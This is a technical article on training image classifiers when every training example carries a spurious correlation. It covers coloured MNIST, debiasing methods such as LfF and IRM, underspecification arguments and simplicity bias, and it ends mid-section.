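# Training classifiers to generalise when every training example carries a spurious correlation

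## What it means for every training example to carry the spurious signal

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "cat". Most are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. To train one, engineers collect labelled pictures and adjust the parameters step by step until the network's outputs match the labels. They want a rule that also works on new pictures, and whether the network learns one depends on the pictures they collected. If every dog in the collection stands on grass, a rule about grass fits the collection as well as a rule about dogs, but it fails on a picture of a dog on a sofa. Researchers call the link between grass and "dog" a spurious correlation, and a classifier's reliance on it a shortcut. Most work on shortcuts deals with links that have exceptions, such as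 a few dogs photographed indoors, but the problem is harder when the link has no exceptions.

Researchers make training sets with a spurious correlation in every example by colouring MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test greyscale images of handwritten digits. They give each digit its own colour, so that every 0 is red, every 1 is green, and so on through ten colours. The label of an image is its digit. The task's designers want the classifier to recognise digits by shape, so shape is the core feature, the property of the image that the label should track. Colour is the spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but will not do so in the intended use.

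The training distribution is the process that supplies the training images, and the test distribution is the process that supplies images afterwards. Here they differ only in how colour relates to the digit. Each colour appears with only one digit in training, whereas a test image of any digit is equally likely to be any of the ten colours. A classifier that relies on colour alone therefore gets every training image right but only about one test image in ten, no better than guessing. Engineers normally catch a bad rule by testing on held-back training images, but in those images colour still matches the digit. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in trained networks, notes that a shortcut can stay hidden for this reason.

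*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines terms that many later papers also use. An image is bias-aligned if the unintended rule (here, "name the digit that goes with this colour") classifies it correctly, as with a red 0, and bias-conflicting if the rule gets it wrong, as with a green 0. The bias ratio $r$ is the share of training images that are bias-aligned. In the paper's recipe, a digit gets its own colour with probability $r$ and each of the nine other colours with probability $(1-r)/9$, so $r = 10\%$ means no correlation. At $r = 99.5\%$, a training set of 60,000 has 300 conflicting images. At $r = 100\%$, the correlation is complete and there are no conflicting images.

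Papers differ in which share they report. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey, 2020) uses "bias ratio" for the aligned share, as above. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Jung, Shim and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of "bias-free" images, meaning conflicting ones, so 0% there means that 100% of the images are aligned. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) uses "bias-ratio" for the conflicting share.

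### How data collection produces the correlation

Colouring digits by class is a laboratory exercise, but ordinary data collection can have the same effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, separates correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds appear against water more often than landbirds do, and this is true outside the dataset. If a photographer's signature appears on the waterbird pictures and on none of the landbird pictures, that correlation comes from how the dataset was assembled. Correlations in the world rarely hold without exception, but a collection procedure can easily produce one that does.

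Darlow and colleagues draw the sampling case as a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. In their example, a classifier distinguishes dogs from cats, and there are two hidden causes: $z_1$, whatever makes the animal a dog or a cat, and $z_2$, whether the scene is outdoors or indoors. The label $y$ depends only on $z_1$, while the image $x$ depends on both causes because it shows the animal and the background. The variable $s$ is 1 if the picture enters the dataset and 0 otherwise. It also depends on both causes, because people photograph their dogs on walks and their cats on the sofa. Dogs and cats both spend time indoors and outdoors, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ are roughly independent in the world. But the dataset contains only pictures with $s = 1$, and in those pictures the animal and background are correlated.

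Statisticians call a variable like $s$ a collider, because two arrows run into it, and they call the resulting distortion collider bias or selection bias. For example, suppose dogs and cats are equally common, each spends half its time outdoors, and people keep every picture of an outdoor dog or an indoor cat but only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rest. The bias ratio is then $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is 99.5% if they keep one in 199 of the other pictures and 100% if they keep none. The animals behave the same way in both cases. The coloured digits fit the same diagram if we start from a pool with all hundred pairs of digit and colour in equal numbers and throw away ninety of the pairs.

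Some medical datasets have come close to this. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many published detectors had been trained on COVID-positive chest X-rays from one source and COVID-negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the sources correlated perfectly with the diagnosis. They rebuilt such a dataset, with 408 positive images from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Networks trained on it did well on held-back images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. This was partly because the networks relied on the small markers that show left and right on an X-ray, whose style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the networks'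 predictions changed accordingly. They concluded that even the remaining performance was partly spurious, because some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, were also present at the new hospitals.

An image can carry the spurious signal by lacking a visible mark. *What is Missing?* (2026) uses skin-lesion images in which colourful patches accompany benign lesions, so the absence of a patch suggests malignancy. A network trained to ignore the presence of patches still misclassified malignant lesions when the researchers inserted patches beside them.

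### Confounding, partial correlation and adversarial perturbations

In the strict sense, a confounder is a common cause. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a glossary for epidemiologists by Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), failing to hold a confounder constant can cause bias, as can holding a collider constant. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, by Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), gives examples of confounding and selection from text classification. In the confounding example, people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes and also quicker to mark a review as helpful, so the type of product links positive tone to helpfulness votes. In the selection example, a dataset includes only films with at least a hundred reviews, and among horror films only the excellent ones get that many, so genre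 and score become linked inside the dataset. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (2026) warns that careful control of confounding does not address selection.

Darlow and colleagues call the spurious feature the "confounding signal", although their diagram shows no common cause of $z_1$ and $z_2$. This loose usage is common in machine learning, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends using "confounder" only in its causal sense.

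A partial spurious correlation is one with a bias ratio below 100%. The signal can be present in every image without predicting the label in every image. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes a hospital where networks could tell, with 100% accuracy, whether a portable X-ray came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward. Pneumonia was more common in one group than in the other, so the signal changed the probability of pneumonia without determining the diagnosis. Under complete correlation, the signal predicts the label in every training image. Some definitions of "spurious" exclude complete correlation because a spurious feature is not supposed to be predictive. The 2024 survey reasonably rejects this, since a feature's relevance depends on the task and a perfect correlation does not make colour part of what makes a digit a 3.

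Adversarial perturbations are a separate problem. An attacker computes a change to an image, too small for a person to see, that makes a trained classifier err. Most research on defences limits the size of this change. The colour of a digit is easy to see, is already in the training set, and was not computed to fool the classifier. Training against tiny perturbations would leave the digits' colours unchanged. Backdoor attacks are more similar to the colour problem. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to a few training images and gives them all the same label. This deliberately creates a spurious correlation.

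### Why 100% differs in kind from 99.5%

The standard remedy for a partial correlation is to give more weight to the examples that break it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) includes a simple version as a baseline, which weights each group of training examples by the inverse of its frequency. For coloured digits, each pair of digit and colour is a group. At a bias ratio of 99.5%, with all digits equally common, red 0s make up 9.95% of the data and each of the ninety conflicting pairs about 0.0056%, or three images in 60,000. Each conflicting image then gets roughly 1,800 times the weight of an aligned one. Three images are not much to learn a green 0 from, but the calculation is sound, and on average it reproduces a dataset in which colour and digit are unrelated.

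At 100%, a green 0 has a frequency of zero, so weighting it by the inverse of its frequency would mean dividing by zero. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) states the general condition: reweighting can stand in for the test distribution only if every combination that occurs in testing has a nonzero probability in training. Epidemiologists call a closely related condition positivity, and Igelström and colleagues distinguish combinations that are missing by chance from combinations that cannot occur. Collecting ten times as much data at 99.5% brings ten times as many green 0s, but at 100% it only adds more red ones.

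Inverse-frequency weights require someone to record the colour of each image. Nam and colleagues designed Learning from Failure (LfF) to do without that. It trains two networks side by side. The first, $f_B$, uses a loss function that strengthens the pull of examples it already classifies correctly, so it settles early on whatever is easiest, which in this case is colour. The second, $f_D$, learns from the same images with a weight on each:

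$$W(x) = \frac{\text{loss of } f_B \text{ on } x}{\text{loss of } f_B \text{ on } x + \text{loss of } f_D \text{ on } x}$$

The colour-based network misclassifies a green 0, so that image has a high loss and a weight close to 1, while a red 0 gets a small weight. At a bias ratio of 99.5%, this weighting raised accuracy on coloured MNIST from 35.34% with standard training (minimising the average loss) to 63.39%. Accuracy was measured on images whose colour is unrelated to the digit.

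Without the 300 conflicting images, the first network fits every training image by colour. The formula still returns weights, but they now rank red 0s against other red 0s. No choice of weights can help, because a rule based on colour classifies every training image correctly, so its weighted error is zero whatever the weights are.

Jung and colleagues ran the experiment. They took datasets with 0.5% conflicting images and deleted those images, so the two versions differ by one image in 200. On coloured MNIST the accuracies, averaged over three runs, were these:

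| Method | How it works | 0.5% conflicting | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no correction | 39.12% | 12.53% |
| LfF | upweights images that a biased network gets wrong | 66.54% | 13.16% |
| DisEnt | builds on LfF and swaps bias features between images | 62.13% | 11.65% |
| BPA | clusters the images and reweights by cluster | 54.52% | 10.08% |
| ReBias | trains against a network built to capture a known type of bias | 70.47% | 14.64% |

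LfF lost 53 points, and its remaining lead over standard training was smaller than the variation between its own runs. On corrupted CIFAR-10, photographs of ten kinds of object in which each kind has its own form of image damage, LfF fell from 25.58% to 15.88%, slightly below standard training at 16.05%. One earlier method, SoftCon, which relies on outside knowledge about the bias, still reached 34.06% on the coloured digits when no training images conflicted with the bias. High accuracy is still possible in that setting, since Jung and colleagues' own method, which generates new images with altered colours, scored 96.16%.

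Accuracy starts to fall before the spurious correlation holds in every training example. Darlow and colleagues quote accuracies for ReBias, on digits with coloured backgrounds, of 88.1% at a bias ratio of 99% and 22.7% at 99.9%. A method can fail while the training set still contains a few examples that break the correlation, if it cannot use them. At exactly 100% there are none, so no improvement in finding or weighting such examples can restore the accuracy.

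Other kinds of correction have the same problem. For tasks where the label influences the input, as a digit influences the pen strokes, Veitch and colleagues derive a condition that a classifier unaffected by the spurious feature must satisfy: among examples with the same label, its predictions must be independent of that feature. With complete correlation all the 3s have one colour, so every classifier satisfies the condition, including one that uses only colour. Tsirigotis and colleagues build on logit adjustment, which during training adds to each label's score according to how often the label occurs with the observed colour, and leaves the network to learn the rest. Their version, which estimates the spurious feature instead of requiring labels for it, improved on standard training in a test where each shape of object appeared in only some of the colours, while most existing methods did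 not. But if logit adjustment is used with known colours on the ten digits, the added scores alone predict every label perfectly. The loss is then zero whatever the network computes, so the network has nothing to learn from.

Nam and colleagues explicitly assume that conflicting examples exist, and argue that they do in real applications. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) treats such examples as necessary for telling spurious features from stable ones. Recent work often still depends on them. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) observes that methods which reweight conflicting examples usually need an initial set of them, and Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, select training images both with and without the spurious correlation. The assumption is probably safe for photographs gathered from many places. It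 is much less safe for data merged from separate sources, one per label, a practice that DeGrave and colleagues also found in work on CT scans and on other diseases.

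## Why the labels cannot show which feature is intended

When every training image carries the spurious signal, no learning algorithm can tell from the images and labels alone that the label means the digit. The labels could have come from either of two imagined worlds. In the digit world, people label each image by its shape. In the colour world, they ignore the shape and write the number that stands for the colour (0 for red, 1 for green, and so on). Both worlds produce the same training set because every digit appears in its matching colour.

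1. Each digit in the training set has its own colour, so the people in both worlds write the same label on every image, and the two training sets are identical.
2. What a learning algorithm returns depends only on its training set, its settings and any random numbers it draws. It therefore returns the same classifier in both worlds or, if it draws random numbers, the same distribution over classifiers.
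3. The correct label for a green 0 is 0 in the digit world and 1 in the colour world. A classifier gives one answer, so it is wrong in at least one of the worlds.

On images whose colour and digit disagree, a classifier's accuracies in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 100%. With only two classes, they add up to exactly 100%. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) point this out for text that fits two rules. With ten classes the sum can be lower, because a classifier that answers 7 to a green 0 is wrong in both worlds.

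When test colours are independent of the digit, one image in ten has its training colour by chance. On those images a classifier can be right in both worlds, which raises the limit slightly:

$$A_{\text{digit}} + A_{\text{colour}} \le 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1$$

With $K$ equally common classes, the accuracies in the two worlds can sum to at most $1 + 1/K$. A classifier that uses only colour scores 10% in the digit world and 100% in the colour world, and one that uses only shape scores the reverse. Tossing a coin between the two rules for each image gives 55% in both. Jung and colleagues' image-generating method, which scored 96.16% in the digit world, would reach at most about 14% in the colour world. It can score this high because it contains an assumption that happens to suit the digit world.

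*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports experiments on simple drawings in three classes, where colour, shape, scale and orientation all predicted the label in training. Two of the three types of network scored near 100% when the test labels followed colour and 33.3% when they followed any other feature. These two accuracies add up to about $1 + 1/3$, the maximum the formula allows.

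This argument holds for any size of training set and any type of classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, proves a general version. Suppose some region of inputs has probability zero in training and positive probability in testing, and nothing constrains the labels there. Then two tasks can agree on all the training data but have opposite labels in that region, so no algorithm given only the training data can guarantee low error on both. For the coloured digits, that region is all the images with mismatched colours. Any method that does well on those images must somehow constrain their labels.

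### An experiment in both worlds

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, built a version of each world. They used two classes and a partial correlation: in both training sets the label matched the shape in 75% of images and the colour in 85%. In one dataset shape kept its link to the label at test time, while colour matched the label in only 10% of test images. In the other, colour kept its link and shape fell to 10%. The test accuracies were these:

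| Method | Information beyond images and labels | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | none | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | none | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | which environment each image came from | 66.4% | 84.7% |

An environment here is a batch of data collected under one set of conditions. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which a single classifier is the best choice in every environment. EIIL is not given the environments, so it infers them from the errors of a biased classifier. EIIL favours shape in both datasets, so it appears to work as well as IRM only in the column where shape is core. IRM succeeds in both because the environments it is given show colour's link to the label changing in one dataset and shape's link changing in the other.

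### Why held-back data from the same source do not help

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe the same ambiguity as a set of classifiers. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the classifiers that a method could return, and let $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ be the average loss of classifier $f$ on the distribution $p$ that supplied the training data. The near-optimal set, which they call the ε-optimal set, is

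$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

For the coloured digits, the shape rule and the colour rule both belong to this set even at $\varepsilon = 0$, if we measure loss as the share of errors. Held-back images from the same source cannot be used to separate the classifiers in the set. If two classifiers each err on at most 1% of such images, they agree on at least 98% of them. Lee and colleagues mention a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have the thin drain that treats it. A classifier that detects drains also does well on held-back patients, because many of them have drains too.

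Far more than two rules fit the training data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, note that a sufficiently flexible network can fit the training data and still label new kinds of input in any way. A test set of 10,000 coloured digits has about 9,000 mismatched images, and there are $10^{9000}$ ways to label them. Benoit and colleagues also prove that collecting many different classifiers does not guarantee a good one. With two classes, one can pick nearly twice as many classifiers as there are test images, with every pair agreeing on at most half of the images, and still have none that beats chance.

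### Training data from several environments

IRM's success raises the hope that data from several places will reveal the core feature. They can, if the spurious feature's link to the label differs between the places. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure that difference with a separation parameter, $\gamma$. They split each input into a stable part $X_{\text{inv}}$, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and a spurious part made up of several coordinates. Let $\mu_{e,j}(x)$ be the average of spurious coordinate $j$ in environment $e$ among inputs whose stable part equals $x$. Then

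$$\gamma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j \left(\max_e \mu_{e,j}(X_{\text{inv}}) - \min_e \mu_{e,j}(X_{\text{inv}})\right)^2\right]}$$

In the digit example, the stable part is the shape, and one spurious coordinate is 1 for red images and 0 for all others. If 90% of images of the digit 0 are red in one environment and 80% are red in another, the gap for that digit and coordinate is 0.1. If every image of a 0 is red in both environments, and every other digit also always appears in its own colour, all the gaps are zero and so is $\gamma$.

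Zhou, Li and colleagues study a linear model with Gaussian noise, where the spurious part is the label multiplied by a vector specific to the environment, plus noise. They prove that if this vector is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the stable part, because the environments in the model differ in nothing else. Data from ten hospitals with the same shortcut would then be no more useful for identifying the stable part than the same amount of data from one hospital.

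A positive $\gamma$ is not always enough, because one spurious coordinate may vary across environments while another stays fixed. If every spurious direction varies enough, the number of examples needed per environment grows in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples it. In the simulations, the method correctly selected 20% of the stable features when $\gamma$ was 0.1 and 100% when it was 0.6.

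The training objective also has to use the variation. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) analyses an objective that rewards compact, well-separated classes. In its model, a stable feature always equals the label and an unstable feature disagrees with the label at some rate. If that rate is zero in every training environment, representations built on either feature reach the best possible score, but the one built on the unstable feature gets every test example wrong once the correlation reverses. At any positive rate below one half, the stable feature scores strictly higher, though the advantage is tiny at low rates. Requiring one encoding of the features to be optimal in every environment does not exclude the unstable feature, even when its disagreement rate varies between environments, because the objective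 measures how far apart the classes are regardless of which label each class has.

Even when the environments contain enough information to identify the stable feature, finding it may take too long. Zhou, Li and colleagues consider a problem in which the label depends on a hidden combination of a few coordinates among many. A moderate number of examples determines this combination, but they assume that no fast (polynomial-time) algorithm can find it. They then add one spurious coordinate whose link to the label differs between environments. Exhaustive search, which scores every candidate direction for predictive accuracy and stability, recovers the stable feature from a moderate number of examples. But a fast algorithm that recovered it would also solve the original problem, contradicting their assumption.

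The result depends on an assumption that similar problems motivate but nobody has derived from a standard conjecture. It also concerns specially constructed worst cases, and the coloured digits are not one of them, since anyone who knows that colour is spurious can convert the images to grey. On coloured digits with informative environments and 500 training images, Zhou, Li and colleagues got 82% from grey images and 72% from IRM. With 2,000 images the gap was only two points.

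### Priors, pretraining and common sense

One might object that the two worlds are not equally plausible. A prior over functions, meaning a preference among rules held before seeing the data, can express this. Bayes' rule shows what the data then contribute. Both rules predict every training label perfectly, so

$$\frac{P(\text{shape rule} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{colour rule} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{shape rule})}{P(\text{colour rule})}$$

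Sixty thousand images do not change the odds of which feature is intended. The objection is still a good one, because the 110% limit applies to the sum of the two accuracies, not to how common each task is. If 99% of tasks with such data were digit tasks, an algorithm that always chose shape would average 99.1%. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) defends priors on similar grounds. No-free-lunch theorems show that no algorithm does well on all conceivable problems, but the paper argues that real problems share a structure that suits neural networks, and that a preference for simple rules is enough when the data are simple.

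Networks favour simple functions even before training, according to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), so this preference cannot come from the labels. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) finds the preference close to optimal for image classification but poorly suited to some other tasks. Even a preference that works well across ordinary image datasets can fail on a particular one, as it does on the coloured digits, where colour is the simpler feature.

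Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset, supplies a different prior. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) shows how it acts in logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted inputs. Training changes the weights only along directions in which the training inputs vary, and leaves them at their starting values along all others. If two inputs, shape and colour, are both $+1$ or both $-1$ in every training example, each training step changes their weights by the same amount, so the difference between the weights stays the same. On a conflicting example, with shape $+1$ and colour $-1$, the classifier's score is that difference, so the starting weights determine the answer and the labels have no effect on it.

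Deep networks are a less clear-cut case, but pretraining can in principle help them when the correlation is complete. The size and direction of its effect depend on the pretraining data. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tinted photographs so that the tint partly predicted the label, pretrained networks were barely more robust than networks trained from scratch. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the pretrained model as a reference, treating a correlation in the new data as spurious if the two features were independent in the pretraining data.

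Common sense also comes from earlier experience. People tend to group unfamiliar objects by shape from a very young age. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, found a milder preference for shape in three models that accept both pictures and text. They gave a model, for example, a green cube called a "dax" and a yellow sphere called a "fep", and then asked about a yellow cube. The preference was generally stronger when the examples were pictures, and in text the models gave more weight to whichever feature the description mentioned first. Word order has no bearing on what a "dax" is, so the models' way of choosing between shape and colour was partly arbitrary. A preference for shape would also be wrong for someone sorting wires by colour.

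### Information that can settle the question

Priors, pretraining and common sense all add information that the labels lack, and researchers can add such information deliberately. LfF and latent adversarial debiasing, the method of Darlow and colleagues, both assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one. If the intended feature is easier, this assumption leads them to treat it as spurious. Researchers can also use known image structure. If recolouring a digit never changes its label, a recoloured training image is a correctly labelled example of a combination of digit and colour that the dataset lacks.

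Unlabelled images from the intended use show that green 0s exist and that the two rules classify them differently. They do not show which rule is right, because the same images could occur in either world, so they help only when combined with some further preference. Benoit and colleagues demonstrated this with a method that trains a second classifier to give different predictions from the first on unlabelled images. Changing the unlabelled set while keeping the labelled data fixed lowered a simple network's score from 89.2% to 55.4% and raised the score of a ResNet, a common image network, from 56.7% to 77.0%.

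A person can also say which feature matters. Si and colleagues gave an early language model 16 examples whose labels fitted both a standard task, such as judging whether a comment is toxic, and an alternative, such as judging its length. On examples where the two tasks called for different answers, the model followed the alternative 30.5% of the time on average. A written instruction to use the alternative raised this to 54.7%, but did not fully override the model's bias toward the standard task.

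The most direct addition is a few labels for images whose features conflict. Lee and colleagues train several classifiers that disagree, then use such labels to choose one. One labelled green 0 can be enough to choose between the shape rule and the colour rule, if training has produced a classifier for each.

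## Why networks learn the easier feature

The labels on the coloured digits fit both a rule based on shape and a rule based on colour, so they don't show which is intended, but networks trained in the standard way almost always learn the colour rule. Researchers attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on the feature that is easiest to compute. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter in small steps that lower the loss.

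"Easy" has three meanings in this literature. A feature can be linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of the pixel values recovers it. It can be learned early, after few training steps or from few examples. It can also be large, covering many pixels or having high numerical values. A coloured background is easy in all three senses, whereas a single bright pixel in a fixed place is linearly decodable but very small. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that there is no general, rigorous definition of a "feature". Most experiments therefore use artificial datasets, where the researchers know which features they put in.

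### One pixel against a whole digit

Darlow and colleagues illustrate the bias with the one-pixel problem, which they credit to Harri Edwards. They reserve ten pixels in the top row of each MNIST image, one for each digit. In every training image, they set the pixel reserved for the digit shown to a fixed value. A network can then get every training label right from either the pen strokes or the reserved pixels.

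To see which it uses, they compute the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the loss would change if that pixel changed slightly. They then compare the ordinary pixels, $z_+$, with the reserved ones, $z_-$:

$$GR(z_+, z_-) = \left\| \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_+} \right\|_2 \Big/ \left\| \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_-} \right\|_2$$

They read a ratio above 1 as favouring the digit and one below 1 as favouring the reserved pixels. The ratio started above 1 and fell below it after about 230 of the 1,000 training steps. Test accuracy was no better than chance.

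The change probably began before the crossover at 230 steps. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the numerator of the ratio adds up 774 gradients and the denominator only ten. If all pixels mattered equally, the ratio would be $\sqrt{774/10}$, or about 8.8. When the ratio reaches 1, a typical reserved pixel already affects the loss about nine times as much as a typical ordinary one.

The ratio shows what the network relies on but not why. A very small classifier gives part of the reason. Suppose it adds up two weighted inputs, a core feature of size $a_c$ and a spurious feature of size $a_s$, and both always have the sign of the label. If the weights start at zero, each training step changes them in proportion to the sizes of their inputs. The contributions to the score, weight times input, then stay in the ratio

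$$\frac{\text{spurious contribution}}{\text{core contribution}} = \left(\frac{a_s}{a_c}\right)^2$$

A spurious feature twice as large as the intended feature contributes four times as much to the classifier's score. When the two features conflict, the larger one determines the prediction. More training does not change this ratio, and as the total score grows, the loss and the weight updates shrink towards zero.

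Size also helps to explain why networks do not always rely on a single predictive pixel. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a small image network on a similar task, adding one pixel of intensity 1 whose position depended on the digit. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. On test images whose pixel belonged to a different digit, the network followed the digit more often than the pixel, even after 100 passes through the data. As they made the pixel brighter, the network relied on it more, and SGD lost its advantage over other training methods. These results do not contradict those of Darlow and colleagues, who used a different network and settings, but together they show that a network does not necessarily rely on a feature just because it is linearly decodable.

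The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects which feature a network learns. Muon is a recent optimiser that gives every direction of an update roughly equal size. On the same data, with the pixel at intensity 1, a network trained with Muon relied more on the pixel than on the digit. With a bright pixel, Muon did better than SGD. The theory of linear networks offers a possible reason. Gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first, taking time proportional to $1/s$ for a pattern of strength $s$, while a simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same rate. SGD's preference for strong patterns therefore helps when the digit is the stronger pattern and hurts when the pixel is.

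### A digit joined to a photograph

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as that feature allows. The paper tests for a bias towards simpler features using images with an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. The digit and the photograph both matched the label in all 50,000 training images.

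Four standard image networks learned to classify images that joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck, with each half indicating the class. When the digit half of each test image was swapped for one from a random image, the networks did no better than guessing. When the photograph half was swapped instead, their scores hardly changed, so they were just as confident when the two halves contradicted each other. The photographs were learnable, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% when it had to tell cars from trucks by the photographs alone. Size does not explain why the networks relied on the digits, because the two halves are equally large and most of the digit half is black.

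Networks can prefer a simpler feature even when it predicts the label less accurately, so the fact that the digit predicts the label slightly better than the photograph may explain that result, but not the preference in general. Shah and colleagues showed this with artificial data. A single cut along one input separated the classes with 95% accuracy. Each of the other inputs predicted the class perfectly, but the two classes alternated along it in seven bands, so separating them took six cuts. Small networks trained on all the inputs used only the simple one and scored about 95% on test data, and tuning the learning rate, batch size and other settings did not help. The same networks reached 100% when the simple input was removed.

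Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, extended the task to four blocks: an MNIST digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each block alone predicted which of two classes an image belonged to. They first trained a small network on each block separately and found that the digit was the easiest to learn. When all four blocks were predictive, every standard network used only the digit. On tests where only one of the other blocks matched the label, no network exceeded 50% accuracy, even with several common forms of regularisation (penalties or constraints meant to improve generalisation).

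Training can make networks learn more than the digit. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in successive rounds with constraints on gradient descent. Networks from later rounds held more information about the photographs in their middle layers.

### A proof for a small network

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proves that a shortcut can suppress a harder feature. Each input in the model is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number, the shortcut, equals the label in a share $1 - \lambda$ of the examples (the bias ratio) and conflicts with it in the remaining $\lambda$. The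 other numbers are random.

The network has one hidden layer, and SGD trains both layers on fresh examples at every step. Training goes through two main phases:

1. At first the network's scores are close to zero, so every example has about the same influence. The third number predicts the label by itself, and its weights grow exponentially. The XOR feature also grows, but each step gives it an extra push smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100.
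2. The network soon classifies the aligned examples with confidence using the third number alone. Their loss then falls, and with it the gradient that would have taught the network XOR. The shortcut keeps growing slowly, and XOR learning almost stops.

With high probability, accuracy then approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting examples as $d$ grows. The same number of examples would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut.

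The proof assumes small starting weights, a sufficiently wide hidden layer and large batches. It also assumes that $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, so conflicting examples become rare as the inputs get longer. The model formally excludes complete correlation ($\lambda = 0$), but the theorem has no lower limit on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is small enough, a whole training run will almost certainly contain no conflicting examples, so the conclusion also applies to complete correlation.

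The result changes when conflicting examples remain common. In simulations with $d = 100$ and a large enough $\lambda$, some hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a single idealised unit that has already learned the shortcut. In that model, the XOR feature grows exponentially at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

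The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples conflict and 0.014 when 0.1% do. It falls to zero as the correlation becomes complete, and at that point a network in this model would never recover from the shortcut, however long it trained. The proof covers only one simple task and one type of network, but it shows that the effect can occur without inputs differing in size, because every input is $+1$ or $-1$. Using inputs of the same kind, *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was easier.

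### Varying ease and predictiveness separately

A network might use a spurious feature because it is easy to learn or because it predicts the label well. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated these causes in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They gave each example two hidden values, a core one that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut whose reliability they could vary. They multiplied each value by its own amplitude and spread it across 100 inputs. Both values were linearly decodable. They then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier.

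When the two values were equally reliable, networks relied too much on the one with the larger amplitude. When the shortcut had 64 times the amplitude, they relied on it too much even when it was right only 85% of the time. The effect was stronger in deeper networks. In images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two values, a standard network relied too much on the larger object, even when its colour was less reliable.

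Linear networks showed little of this bias, which seems to conflict with the calculation for the two-input classifier. The difference is that both features sometimes failed in these experiments, and the failures let a linear classifier correct its weights. Under complete correlation there are no failures to learn from. Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition that shows how the degree of correlation matters. In a linearised model of a network, the spurious feature grows faster at first if

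$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

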